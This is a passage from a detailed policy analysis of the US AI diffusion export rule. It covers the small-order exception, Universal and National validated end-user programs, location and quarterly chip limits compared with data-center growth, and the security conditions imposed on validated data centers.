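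Front companies might not even have needed to move the chips. Under AIA, buyers in Tier 1 had to promise not to rent outsiders computing power for training the largest models, but the LPP certificate didn't include that promise. The LPP exception itself would not have prevented several companies from putting their servers in one building and renting them all to the same customer.

Patel and colleagues called LPP "the loophole". They expected smugglers who already dealt in small quantities to continue, but to leave more of a paper trail. They noted that Huawei had used a complicated network of shell companies to obtain chips and chipmaking tools, and predicted that the US government would fail to stop similar schemes under LPP.

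Anthropic, the American AI developer, supported the diffusion rule but considered the limit too high. It noted that an order for 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, needed no review, and that Chinese firms were quickly setting up shell companies in other countries. It proposed no new figure because a lower limit would also affect legitimate customers. Instead, it suggested that the four departments that reviewed validated end users choose one.

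Neither source estimates how many smuggled chips travel in small orders. The cases Anthropic cites are large, including what it describes as a $390 million scheme in Singapore to supply DeepSeek with Nvidia servers. At the price Anthropic gives, that is about ten times one buyer's yearly limit. Under LPP, the organizers would have needed either a license or about ten front companies, a requirement that would have hindered them little given the money involved.

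Much larger purchases would have been harder to hide. After the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have bought hundreds of thousands of chips, according to an industry source in The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. FDD (2026) calls the number unclear but notes that orders from Southeast Asia surged during a boom in data center construction. These subsidiaries could not have used LPP openly because their parents were in Tier 3. Buying even 100,000 B200s in a year would have taken about 134 front companies, and BIS would have had a reasonable chance of noticing some of them.

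How well LPP would have worked also depends on the rules it replaced, which differed by country. Sales to Malaysia and Brazil had needed no license, so the certificates would have given BIS new information about them. But BIS would have given up the chance to review small orders from the Emirates in advance.

### How many orders LPP would have covered

Export Compliance Daily reported the White House's claim that orders within the limit were the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders. PYMNTS's *Data Centers, AI Rules, Chip Limits and OpenAI Talks Policy* adds that the buyers are typically universities and research organizations. Neither account gives a percentage.

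The claim is plausible, but it is about orders rather than chips. Suppose exporters received 95 orders for 100 H100s each and five for 20,000 each. Small orders would make up 95 percent of the orders but less than 9 percent of the chips. The administration could therefore have been right that most customers would not need a license, and the industry right that the rule affected most of its sales. Patel and colleagues add that smugglers may also place mostly small orders.

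The claim is also hard to reconcile with BIS's estimate that the whole rule would add only 800 submissions. Exporters had to send BIS a certificate even for small orders, so a few hundred universities could have accounted for most of the 800. One official told reporters that BIS had enough resources to enforce the rule but could use more, and Anthropic asked for more enforcement funding.

### Proposals to lower the limit

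In spring 2025, Trump administration officials considered reducing the limit to 500 H100s, according to The Express Tribune and Verdict. At that limit, about 7.9 million TPP, a smuggler would have needed more than three times as many front companies to obtain the same number of chips, and a university would have been left with only one full rack of GB300s a year. After the department abandoned the rule, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed removing exceptions for small orders among the options for a replacement.

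## Universal validation for Tier 1 data-center companies

A Universal VEU let a company headquartered in Tier 1 build data centers in any country outside Tier 3 under a single authorization. The chips it installed did not count toward the host country's cap. In return, the company had to keep at least three-quarters of its computing power in Tier 1 and, if it was American, at least half in the United States.

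Under the data-center program of October 2024, approval in one country gave a company no rights in another, and a validated data center needed separate permission to send chips abroad. These limits were in the earlier text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation, *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*.

### Applying and adding sites

The owner of the chips applied for universal validation and certified that it would follow the guidelines in supplement no. 10 to part 748, which contain the location limits and security standards. One company may own a data center's building while another owns the servers and a third runs them. The Bureau of Industry and Security let the chips' owner use another company's building if the other companies involved agreed in writing to meet the guidelines that the owner could not meet itself.

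A company that operated chips for their owner needed its own Universal VEU. Only Tier 1 companies could get one, so a US owner could not have hired a Malaysian company to operate its servers in Johor. The rule's preamble, however, required only that the operator have "a VEU authorization", and a Malaysian company might have obtained a National VEU.

BIS aimed to decide on each complete application within 30 days. It also promised not to add requirements beyond the published guidelines when it granted one. Patel and colleagues expected the process to be easy for the largest US cloud companies, but noted that four departments had to approve each application, which could slow the process.

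Adding a site took longer than getting validated, because the company had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the new address 180 days before any chips went there. Sites named in the original application did not have this wait, so applicants had a reason to list every location they were considering. A company also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a country it had not already mentioned to BIS. BIS said it could respond by requiring a license for the transfer or setting extra conditions for entering the country.

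By 29 January 2025, the US export filing system had a code for these shipments, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice to exporters.

### The three location limits

The limits were percentages of a company's total AI computing power, measured in TPP. The table applies them to two US companies.

| Limit | Company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents | Company with 100,000 H100-equivalents |
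|---|---|---|
| At most 25 percent outside Tier 1 | 250,000 | 25,000 |
| At most 7 percent in any one country outside Tier 1 | 70,000 | 7,000 |
| At most 50 percent outside the United States (US companies only) | 500,000 | 50,000 |

The larger company would have needed at least four Tier 2 countries to use its full 25 percent. It could have put 70,000 H100-equivalents in each of Malaysia, India and Brazil and the remaining 40,000 in Kenya. That would have left room for another 250,000 in allied countries such as Japan and Ireland, with 500,000 at home.

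The total includes the new chips. A company with a million H100-equivalents in the United States and none abroad could therefore have added about 75,000 in Malaysia, because 75,000 is 7 percent of 1,075,000.

The limits applied only to companies with a Universal VEU, though CSIS describes them as obligations on US companies in general. Companies from other Tier 1 countries did not have to keep any chips in the United States. A Japanese company, for example, could have kept three-quarters of its chips in Japan and the rest in Tier 2 countries.

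BIS would have checked the 50 percent limit on 1 February and 1 August each year, when validated companies had to report their chips. It gave no dates for the other two limits, which apparently applied whenever a company moved or installed chips. The wording prohibited only moving and installing, so a company would probably not have broken the rule if scrapping old servers in Texas raised its share in Malaysia above 7 percent.

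The reporting clause seems to have contained a mistake. It required companies to report the chips installed at every facility except those in Macau, Country Group D:5 and "countries not listed" in Tier 1. Read literally, this exempted data centers in Tier 2, which BIS had the most reason to watch. Another clause, however, required a breakdown of each company's computing power in all countries outside Tier 3.

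### Why the limits favored the largest companies

The same percentage limits were harder for smaller companies to meet, because customers and power contracts come in fixed sizes. Suppose a customer in Malaysia wanted a cluster of 20,000 H100s. A validated company that already had a million could have built it without changing any other plans. A company with 100,000, all in the United States, would also have had to buy about 166,000 for Tier 1, bringing its total to about 286,000, to stay within the 7 percent limit.

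CSIS's estimate for the country cap implies a price of about $25,000 per H100. At that price, the smaller company would have had to spend over $4 billion on chips in Tier 1 to be allowed a $500 million cluster in Malaysia.

A Universal VEU offered the smallest companies almost no benefit. A company with 24,000 H100s could have placed about 1,700 in any one Tier 2 country, roughly the number it could buy each year without validation under the exception for small orders. It would also have had to meet 19 separate requirements, by the counts of both CSIS and Patel and colleagues. Many of these cost about as much for a small company as for a large one.

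Smaller companies could instead apply for a National VEU, which validated them for one country at a time and gave every company the same fixed limit. They could also apply for ordinary licenses, which carried a presumption of approval for companies headquartered in Tier 1. The 7 percent limit exceeded the country cap of about 49,900 H100s only for companies that owned more than 713,000. A smaller company might therefore have received more chips through licenses, if other buyers had not used up the cap. But it would have had to submit a purchase order to BIS and wait for a decision each time, while a validated competitor could keep shipping to its approved sites.

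The limits also grew with the company. A company that doubled its chips in Tier 1 countries could double its chips in Malaysia, whereas the country cap stayed the same through 2027.

### Which chips counted

The total covered all chips above the 3A090.a limits that belonged to the company or to "all its subsidiary and parent entities". It included chips bought before 2025, which the country cap did not count, and chips from makers other than Nvidia, so Google could have included its own AI processors if they met the limits. Because the total was based on ownership, it would also have included chips stored in a US warehouse until electricity was available.

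Rented chips did not count toward the total of the company renting them. This mattered for a developer such as OpenAI, which in early 2025 relied mostly on chips belonging to Microsoft and other cloud companies. A US developer that owned 100,000 H100s and rented 400,000 more in Texas could have installed 7,000 of its own in India. If it had owned all 500,000, it could have installed 35,000, with the same computing power at home.

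Renting abroad had the opposite effect. A company that had reached the 7 percent limit in India could have rented more chips there from another validated company, which would have counted toward the other company's limit. A company therefore did best under the rule by owning chips at home and renting them abroad. One developer could have depended on Tier 2 far more than the percentages suggest, although the industry as a whole could not have exceeded the limits, since every validated owner still had to stay within its own.

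The guidelines did not define ownership, which is often complicated for AI chips. A cloud company may set up a separate company with outside investors that buys the chips and leases them to the cloud company for most of their useful life. Whether those chips belonged to a "subsidiary" would have depended on the details of the deal. The wording was also unclear about sister companies. The exception for chip manufacturing defined a company to include "other subsidiaries of the same parent", but the location limits mentioned only subsidiaries and parents.

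A company could apply for Universal VEU status if either it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Tier 1, whereas AIA, the exception for Tier 1 buyers, required both to be. A London company with an Indian parent could apparently have applied, but it would have gained little if most of the parent's chips were in India, because those counted toward the 25 percent limit.

### Keeping frontier training in allied countries

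The limits served Jake Sullivan's stated aim of keeping frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated the same aim in its press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). BIS also accepted that US developers might need to store their models abroad to serve foreign customers well. In *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) interpreted the 50 percent limit as a way to keep the United States at the center of frontier training.

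The percentages alone would not have achieved this. The larger company in the table could have built a cluster of 70,000 H100s in Malaysia, which could perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak. A separate condition barred validated companies from training a model above the model-weight threshold outside Tier 1 without BIS's permission. The 50 percent limit also did not guarantee that the largest clusters would be in the United States. A US company could have built its biggest training center in Norway and spread an equal amount of computing power across dozens of smaller sites at home.

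The location limits were more useful as insurance. BIS might not have noticed a forbidden training run until it was over, and a host government could have seized a data center or threatened to cut off its power. With at most 7 percent of its chips in any one Tier 2 country, a company could have left that country and kept most of its business. BIS did not give this reason, but it explains why the rule set a limit for each country as well as for Tier 2 as a whole.

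### Oracle and Microsoft in Malaysia

Malaysia was the most likely place for a US company to reach the 7 percent limit. CSIS judged that Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment there would probably exceed it, and Patel and colleagues described Oracle as "way over the limitations". Neither gives a number of chips, but the spending figure can be used to roughly check their claims.

If AI chips made up the same share of Oracle's spending in Malaysia as elsewhere, $6.5 billion there would be 7 percent of a worldwide total of about $93 billion. Oracle's worldwide capital spending for all purposes was about $21 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2025. At that pace, Oracle would have taken more than four years to spend $93 billion.

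We can also do the test by counting chips. If half of the $6.5 billion went to H100s at $25,000 each, Oracle would have had 130,000 in Malaysia and needed almost 1.9 million in total. CSIS cites a projection that all US AI labs and large cloud companies would deploy 14.3 million AI processors in the United States by the end of 2025. Oracle's total would have been equivalent to about an eighth of that, which seems far too many for one of the smaller companies in the group.

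If Oracle had owned 500,000 H100-equivalents, the limit would have allowed 35,000 in Malaysia, which would have cost about $900 million, or 13 percent of the planned investment. The judgment that Oracle would exceed the limit is therefore convincing, unless most of the money was for buildings and ordinary servers. The guidelines gave no transition period to companies already over a limit. Oracle could have expanded faster in Tier 1, as CSIS suggested, or applied for licenses instead of using a Universal VEU.

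The case of Microsoft is weaker. Patel and colleagues wrote that its Malaysian plans would put it "right up against the line", so it could not take over much of the data center space that other companies might have to give up. But Microsoft had announced an investment of only $2.2 billion in Malaysia over four years, and in January 2025 it said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers that fiscal year, more than half in the United States. On those figures, Malaysia would have received less than 1 percent of Microsoft's annual spending on AI data centers. Patel and colleagues track individual data centers and may have known of larger plans. But they also wrote that the 7 and 25 percent limits were highly unlikely to constrain US hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and they found these companies safely within the 50 percent limit.

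### Effects on competition among cloud companies

Patel and colleagues called the rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google", meaning it served the companies it was supposed to regulate. They expected it to hurt cloud companies from Tier 2 countries and the owners of data centers planned there.

CSIS described a hypothetical developer in Malaysia that borrows heavily to build an AI data center and needs a tenant quickly to repay its loans. A local cloud company might wait months for national validation while the building stood empty, so the developer would lease to a US company that already had a Universal VEU. Once local customers had moved their data to the US company's systems and trained their staff on them, switching providers would be expensive.

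The 180-day notice would have delayed a validated company's first shipment to any building it had not already reported to BIS, so CSIS overstated one step in this argument when it wrote that validated companies could deploy chips immediately. A local company whose application went smoothly might have been ready just as soon.

The more favorable view is that a Universal VEU let companies expand abroad without asking permission for each sale. CSIS itself called it "a near-universal hall pass". The benefit depended on the country. In the United Arab Emirates, where every order had needed a license since 2023, validation would have let Microsoft import chips faster and more predictably. In Malaysia and Brazil, Microsoft had needed no license before the diffusion rule, so validation would only have restored part of the freedom the rule took away. Microsoft's advantage there would have come from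 the tighter restrictions on its local competitors.

There is good evidence that the rule would have strengthened large US cloud companies, at least against smaller American rivals and companies from Tier 2. The claim of regulatory capture also implies that these companies shaped the rule or wanted it. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's public criticism of the rule's treatment of Tier 2 countries in February 2025. Patel and colleagues also predicted that most of the largest specialist AI cloud companies, including CoreWeave and Nebius, would be unaffected because they could grow in Tier 1 and get licenses for Tier 2.

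Goujon and colleagues objected to the percentages themselves, writing that the rule's ratios and caps "defy market logic in some cases". A cloud company normally builds where it finds customers, cheap power and available land. Under the 7 percent limit, a company with a strong business in India might have had to turn away customers there because it had not expanded fast enough in places such as Ohio.

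BIS did not use such ratios in its July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates, so Microsoft and Oracle can expand there regardless of what share of their computing power they keep in the United States.

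## National validation for data centers in a single country

A National VEU let a company receive controlled chips at its data centers in one country without a license for each shipment. Each validated company had its own limit, which rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.064 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). These chips did not count toward the host country's cap. According to CSIS, a Tier 2 company that wanted large amounts of computing power had to obtain this validation or work with a Tier 1 company that had a Universal VEU.

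### Who could apply

Any company headquartered outside Tier 3 could apply, including companies from Tier 1. A company needed a separate authorization for each country, so a Singapore company planning data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia had to apply twice. The Bureau of Industry and Security could add requirements based on the risks of each location, which it had promised not to do for Universal VEU applicants. Its 30-day target for deciding on universal applications did not apply to national ones.

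A medium-sized Tier 1 company might have preferred the National VEU. In early 2025, a Canadian company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could have placed up to 40,000 of them in India under a National VEU, but only 7,000 under a Universal VEU, which had a limit of 7 percent per country. The Universal VEU allowed more in a single country only for companies that owned more than about 570,000 H100-equivalents, a threshold that would have risen to about 4.6 million by 2027.

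The loosely worded eligibility clause covered companies "located" in an eligible country as well as those headquartered there. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia seemed to qualify under this clause, but the ownership conditions for all validated companies would have excluded it.

BIS was inconsistent about the role of governments. Under § 748.15 of the EAR, the United States "may" seek assurances from the government of the country where the data center would be built. But under the guidelines in supplement no. 10, a company from outside Tier 1 was eligible only if "their government" had an arrangement with the United States. For an Indian company building in Kenya, the first provision refers to Kenya's government and the second to India's.

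If an arrangement between the two governments was compulsory, the first applicants from each country could have met every security condition and still had to wait for diplomats to negotiate it. Either government could also have ended the arrangement later, and BIS could then have revoked the company's validation. BIS did not say whether the assurances that raised a country's cap would also have met this requirement.

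### Customer lists and proof of location

National and universal applicants had to meet the same security conditions, but BIS asked national applicants for two more things.

An applicant had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it. After approval, the company had to send BIS a list of its current customers every January and July. This was less than BIS had required under its October 2024 rule, which made every validated data center describe how each customer was using its computing power. Under the diffusion rule, BIS would have learned that a start-up was renting chips from a validated company, but not how many.

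The second was an explanation of how the company could verify that its chips were still in the authorized country. BIS gave one example, "ping times to nearby secure servers". A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another, which replies immediately. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within about 100 kilometers of the server, because the signal has to go there and back.

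Suppose a secure server in Kuala Lumpur pings a chip and gets a reply in 5 milliseconds. The chip is within 500 kilometers, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, from which a reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. It could still be in Singapore, about 300 kilometers away. If a data center is in Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, an inspector could hardly tell from ping times which of the two countries it is in. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so only a fast reply is good evidence of location.

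The server also has to verify which chip is replying. Otherwise a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer for chips that had gone to China. One solution is for each chip to sign its replies with a secret key that nobody can copy, but BIS did not require this. It asked only for "an overview of the applicant's ability" to verify location, and set no standard for how accurate or frequent the checks had to be. Universal applicants did not have to provide this overview, although their chips were just as easy to move.

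### The quarterly limits

The table gives the limit for each company in each country. The last column compares that limit with the standard country cap of 790 million TPP.

| Quarter | Limit (TPP) | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the country cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 0.8 |
| 2025, second | 949,500,000 | 60,000 | 1.2 |
| 2025, third | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 | 1.6 |
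| 2025, fourth | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| 2026, first | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 | 2.4 |
| 2026, second | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 | 3.4 |
| 2026, third | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 | 4.4 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | 5.4 |
| 2027, all four | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 6.4 |

From the second quarter of 2025, one validated company could have had more chips than BIS would have licensed to all the unvalidated companies in a country over three years. By 2027, it could have had more than six times as many.

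Each figure is a running total. A company that had 80,000 H100s in India in September 2025 could have added 20,000 in October, when the limit rose to 100,000. It could also have replaced any chips that had failed.

BIS was less clear about whether the limit included chips that a company already had in January 2025. The regulation describes the limit as an "installed base" and makes no exception for older chips, although it makes one for the country cap. The preamble suggests that BIS would count only exports after the rule took effect, for both validated companies and countries. A company with 20,000 older H100s in Brazil could have added another 20,000 in early 2025 under the regulation's wording, or 40,000 under the preamble's.

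The limits applied separately in each country, and BIS set no worldwide maximum for a nationally validated company. An Indian company with validations in India, Kenya and Brazil could have had 320,000 H100-equivalents in each country by 2027. The 2027 limit equals 84,400 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips.

All nine limits are exact multiples of 15,825 TPP, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) evidently started with numbers of H100s here too. It raised the limit by 20,000 chips a quarter until early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter until early 2027, and kept it flat after that. BIS explained on its website that a three-year schedule would give companies predictability while slowing the spread of the largest clusters.

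### One generation behind the frontier

BIS wrote in the preamble that it had analyzed how large a cluster the biggest AI models required and how fast those clusters would probably grow. It set the limits at about "12 months, or one generation, behind" the size it believed developers would need for the most advanced models. It did not publish the analysis, but readers can infer its forecast by moving each limit back a year. For example, the limit of 120,000 H100s for early 2026 implies that BIS believed a frontier model would need about that many in early 2025.

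On this reading, BIS believed that frontier training needed 40,000 H100s in early 2024 and would need 320,000 in early 2026, a doubling every eight months. The flat limit for 2027 would then imply that frontier clusters stopped growing in 2026, which BIS probably did not expect. It may not have wanted to commit itself that far ahead.

Harithas (2025) also reads the rule as keeping Tier 2 at least a generation behind the frontier, but he places the frontier at 10^26 operations, the threshold for the control on model weights. The quarterly limits do not fit a fixed threshold. At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, even the 40,000 H100s allowed in early 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about ten weeks, and 320,000 could do it in nine days. If a company had trained such a model in Tier 2 without the required permission, the quarterly limit would have kept its cluster smaller than those of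 the leading developers.

### The schedule against actual data centers

Epoch AI estimates the computing power of large data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than BIS's implied forecast. The next table compares the limits with the largest data center in the world on the first day of the quarter and a year earlier. If BIS had forecast perfectly and the largest site were also the largest training cluster, the second and third columns would match.

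| Quarter | Limit (H100-equivalents) | Largest data center a year earlier | Largest data center at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, fourth | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2026, first | 120,000 | 100,000 | 470,000 |
| 2026, second | 170,000 | 200,000 | 690,000 |
| 2026, third | 220,000 | 300,000 | 1,110,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 270,000 | 300,000 | 1,110,000 |
| 2027, first | 320,000 | 470,000 | Not yet known |
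| 2027, second | 320,000 | 690,000 | Not yet known |
| 2027, third and fourth | 320,000 | 1,110,000 | Not yet known |

BIS's forecast was quite accurate for the first two years. Through the end of 2026, a validated company at its limit would have had about as much computing power as the world's largest data center had a year earlier. The limit for the end of 2027 was 320,000 H100-equivalents, which the largest site passed more than two years earlier, in October 2025.

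The record grew so fast that a one-year lag meant a large difference in size. In the third quarter of 2026, a company at its limit would have had a fifth of the computing power of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis. That site grew from 278,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 1.11 million in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). It was still the largest in November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

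The difference would have been larger under BIS's measure, TPP, because the GB300's TPP is based on its 4-bit speed, whereas Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed. SpaceX's stock-market filing lists 110,000 GB200s and at least 330,000 GB300s for Colossus 2, including the expansion that Epoch AI dates to June 2026. Their combined TPP is about 24 billion, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The limit for that summer was about 14 percent of this total.

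### Sites and training clusters

A data center's total computing power can overstate the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that companies may divide a site among several users or run many jobs at once. Colossus 2, for example, has three users: SpaceX's AI division, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. The buildings that Epoch AI counts as one data center can also be several kilometers apart, with or without a network between them.

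If the largest training clusters were half the size of the largest sites, the 2026 limits would have been about six months behind the frontier rather than twelve. The limits would have been ahead of the frontier only if no developer had trained on more than about a quarter of the largest site.

SpaceX's filing describes individual clusters as well as the whole site. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200s, equivalent to 278,000 H100s, and Epoch AI believes it was running by October 2025. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reports the same number of chips. A nationally validated company could not have matched that cluster until January 2027, about 14 months later. This supports the conclusion that BIS's limits were roughly one generation behind, although it does not show that SpaceX used the whole cluster for one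 model.

Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and it derives many of its computing figures from power. Every limit before early 2027 differs from the previous year's record by less than that factor, while the early 2027 limit is lower than the record by a factor of almost 1.5. Developers can also train one model across several sites, and if they did, the frontier was further ahead than these figures suggest.

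### Large sites in Tier 2 countries

Some data centers in Tier 2 countries have since grown beyond the limit BIS would have set for one nationally validated company. Epoch AI estimates that the DayOne site at Nusajaya in Malaysia had 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, when the limit would have been 120,000. At least three nationally validated companies would have had to share the site. A single company with a Universal VEU would have needed about 4 million H100-equivalents worldwide to put that many in Malaysia.

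In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI, would have 250,000 H100-equivalents that December, just within the quarter's limit of 270,000. It projected 2 million by January 2028, more than six times the flat limit for 2027. With national validation, G42 could have opened the first part of the site on schedule, but it would have needed other chip owners or a much higher limit to complete it.

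### Pooling by several companies

BIS expressly allowed several companies in one country to hold national validation, each with its own full limit, and set no maximum number of companies. In the third quarter of 2026, five companies at their limits would together have had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, as many as Colossus 2. BIS's promise to keep Tier 2 clusters a generation behind therefore applied only to individual companies.

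The rule did not prohibit validated companies from connecting their data centers or renting them to the same customer, but BIS told companies that would jointly own and operate a data center to submit a joint application. Joint applicants would presumably have shared one limit, so companies had a reason to apply separately and connect their clusters afterward.

BIS also did not define "company" for the per-company limit, although for Universal VEUs it counted the chips of parents and subsidiaries together. As a result, two subsidiaries of the same Indian conglomerate might have argued that each was entitled to 320,000 H100-equivalents, although the departments reviewing their applications could have refused the second application.

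Other conditions would have made pooling less useful. The ban on unauthorized training in Tier 2 above the model-weight threshold covered training a model "in whole or in part", so each company contributing to a shared training run would have broken the ban, even if its part was small. The companies also could not have moved their chips into one company's data center without separate authorization. They could still have pooled their clusters to run finished models or train smaller ones, which concerned BIS much less.

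To detect a forbidden run, BIS would have had to notice that several companies were working together. The same customer appearing on several lists would have been a clue, but a large bank might rent from three cloud companies for ordinary reasons. The descriptions of use that BIS had required in 2024 would have helped it distinguish the two cases. BIS could attach extra conditions to a National VEU, so it could also have made each company agree not to combine its cluster with others.

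## Security conditions for validated data centers

Universal and national applicants had to accept nearly the same security conditions, which BIS set out in 19 numbered paragraphs. BIS wanted to stop the theft and diversion of chips, keep Chinese companies from gaining influence over the data centers, and prevent spies from copying the most advanced models. The conditions were still in the regulations (*Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*) in August 2026, although the Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

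| Purpose | Paragraphs | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Record and ownership | 1, 2, 3, 13 | A credible security plan, no military ties, no Chinese control |
| Movement of chips | 4, 5, 6 | No transfers to Tier 3; for a Universal VEU, advance notices and location limits |
| Use | 7, 8, 9 | Limits on training, storing model weights and customers' activities |
| Oversight | 10, 11, 12, 19 | Chip counts, records, inspections and penalties |
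| Buildings and networks | 14, 15 | Physical security and cybersecurity |
| Shipping and disposal | 16, 17 | A record of who holds the chips, and secure disposal |
| Staff | 18 | Background checks and a program against insider threats |

Under paragraph 1, a company could qualify with a credible plan for security, export compliance and human rights instead of a track record, so a new company could apply before it had run a data center.

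### Military ties

A validated company had to be "free of ties" to military and military-intelligence end users, which the EAR define elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied this condition to the company's parents and subsidiaries, and to its employees in their professional roles, and counted research agreements and joint activities as ties.

BIS did not specify which countries' militaries it meant, and the definition of a military end user in § 744.21 includes national armed services, national police and government intelligence organizations of any country. Read literally, the ban would have disqualified a French cloud company that did research with the French army. It would also have cast doubt on the eligibility of G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

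BIS probably had Tier 3 militaries in mind, but its application requirements also support a broader reading. *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* required every applicant to describe its business with any government or military, and required data centers to describe separately their dealings with Tier 3 governments and militaries.

### Chinese investments, equipment and shareholders

Since January 2025, the Treasury Department has barred Americans from some investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI, and has required them to report others. Validated companies, their parents and their subsidiaries had to follow these rules whatever their nationality. A validated Malaysian cloud company buying part of a Chinese AI start-up would have had to obey American investment law, but would have reported to BIS instead of the Treasury.

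A company also had to show that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on advanced chips and networking equipment from Tier 3 companies, as well as on equipment and services that US telecommunications regulators consider a security threat. This would have excluded Huawei's most powerful AI processors and much of its network equipment. The application form, however, required only a plan to "limit" such equipment in the data center and its supply chain. The difference would have mattered to a Gulf telephone company with a Huawei mobile network, which could have built a data center without Chinese equipment fairly easily but would have needed years to replace the whole network.

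BIS allowed some Chinese shareholders, but companies had to report any stake or similar debt held by a Tier 3 company or by anyone on certain US restricted lists. Companies whose shares traded mainly on a Tier 1 stock exchange could leave out investments below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, so the threshold was $1 million for any company worth more than $100 million. That is a tiny part of a company such as Microsoft, and large listed companies often cannot identify the final owners of stakes that small. A company listed in Mumbai had no minimum, so it would have had to report a Chinese investor with a single share.

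Reviewers would then have judged whether the company was free of Tier 3 ownership, control or influence, using standards that the US government applies to contractors with access to classified information. They would have considered its finances, its managers' links to Tier 3 governments and its record of technology transfers. BIS set no maximum percentage for Tier 3 ownership. A company with a large Chinese minority shareholder could have passed the ordinary headquarters test, but it would have had much more trouble becoming a validated end user.

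### What customers could do with rented chips

Paragraph 9 made validated companies responsible for preventing several uses of their chips, including work for Tier 3 militaries and intelligence services, and human rights abuses such as censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive genetic collection. Companies also had to conduct "end user due diligence", but BIS did not specify how to verify a customer's identity or owners. Applicants did have to explain how they would control customers' access and how much computing power different uses would need.

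The training restriction in paragraph 7 covered more than data centers in Tier 2. A validated company also needed permission to rent computing power in any country to a customer headquartered outside Tier 1 for training a model above the model-weight threshold. Read literally, this applied even to an American cloud company's business in the United States, where companies without validation needed no such permission.

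The limits on other uses were looser. Customers could run finished models on rented chips. They could also fine-tune a covered model (train it further) using up to a quarter of the operations in its original training, or 2.5 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 10^26. The supplement did not generally bar a validated company from renting chips to an ordinary Chinese business that wanted to run a model.

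CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), a comment on the rule, recommended keeping the model-weight protections because they effectively controlled remote access. If the administration dropped them, CNAS wanted identity checks on customers using enough computing power for frontier training. These checks would have been easier to enforce than paragraph 9, because a cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer uses more easily than it can find out what the customer uses it for.

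### Shipping, chip counts and inspections

A validated company had to agree on a security plan with its supplier before any chips shipped. It had to use approved carriers, record who held the chips at each stage, check the delivery on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. A thief could move a server across several borders in that time, so the reports would have helped more with investigating thefts than with stopping them. Companies also needed a verifiable way to dispose of old chips.

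BIS required two sets of reports twice a year and did not explain why it needed both. Under § 748.15, a company had to report its inventory and the dates it received its chips by 15 January and 15 July. Under the supplement, it had to submit a fuller count on 1 February and 1 August, covering each facility and the chips of all its parents and subsidiaries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could inspect records and facilities. Companies had to keep records for five years and tell BIS whenever they failed to meet a condition. BIS could respond by revoking their validation in one country or worldwide, or by refusing them more chips. It planned to publish a list of validated companies, but companies could give a corporate address instead of a data center's location.

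### The security standards due in January 2026

Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the building, network and staff standards in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. To be validated before then, they only had to certify that they would meet the deadline. A nationally validated company could therefore have installed 100,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2025, before the main security standards applied.

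Paragraph 14 used FedRAMP High as its baseline, a set of about 400 controls covering areas such as access, encryption, monitoring and incident response for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. BIS added nine controls from the federal catalogue that FedRAMP draws on, including break-in tests of the building and a security operations center. An independent assessor that had already certified a FedRAMP High cloud provider had to confirm compliance every year.

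BIS also borrowed some construction standards from the Defense Department's manual for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

Companies also needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", which would have been difficult if the host government seized them. A company could encrypt its data and keep the keys abroad, but it could hardly stop soldiers from taking the servers.

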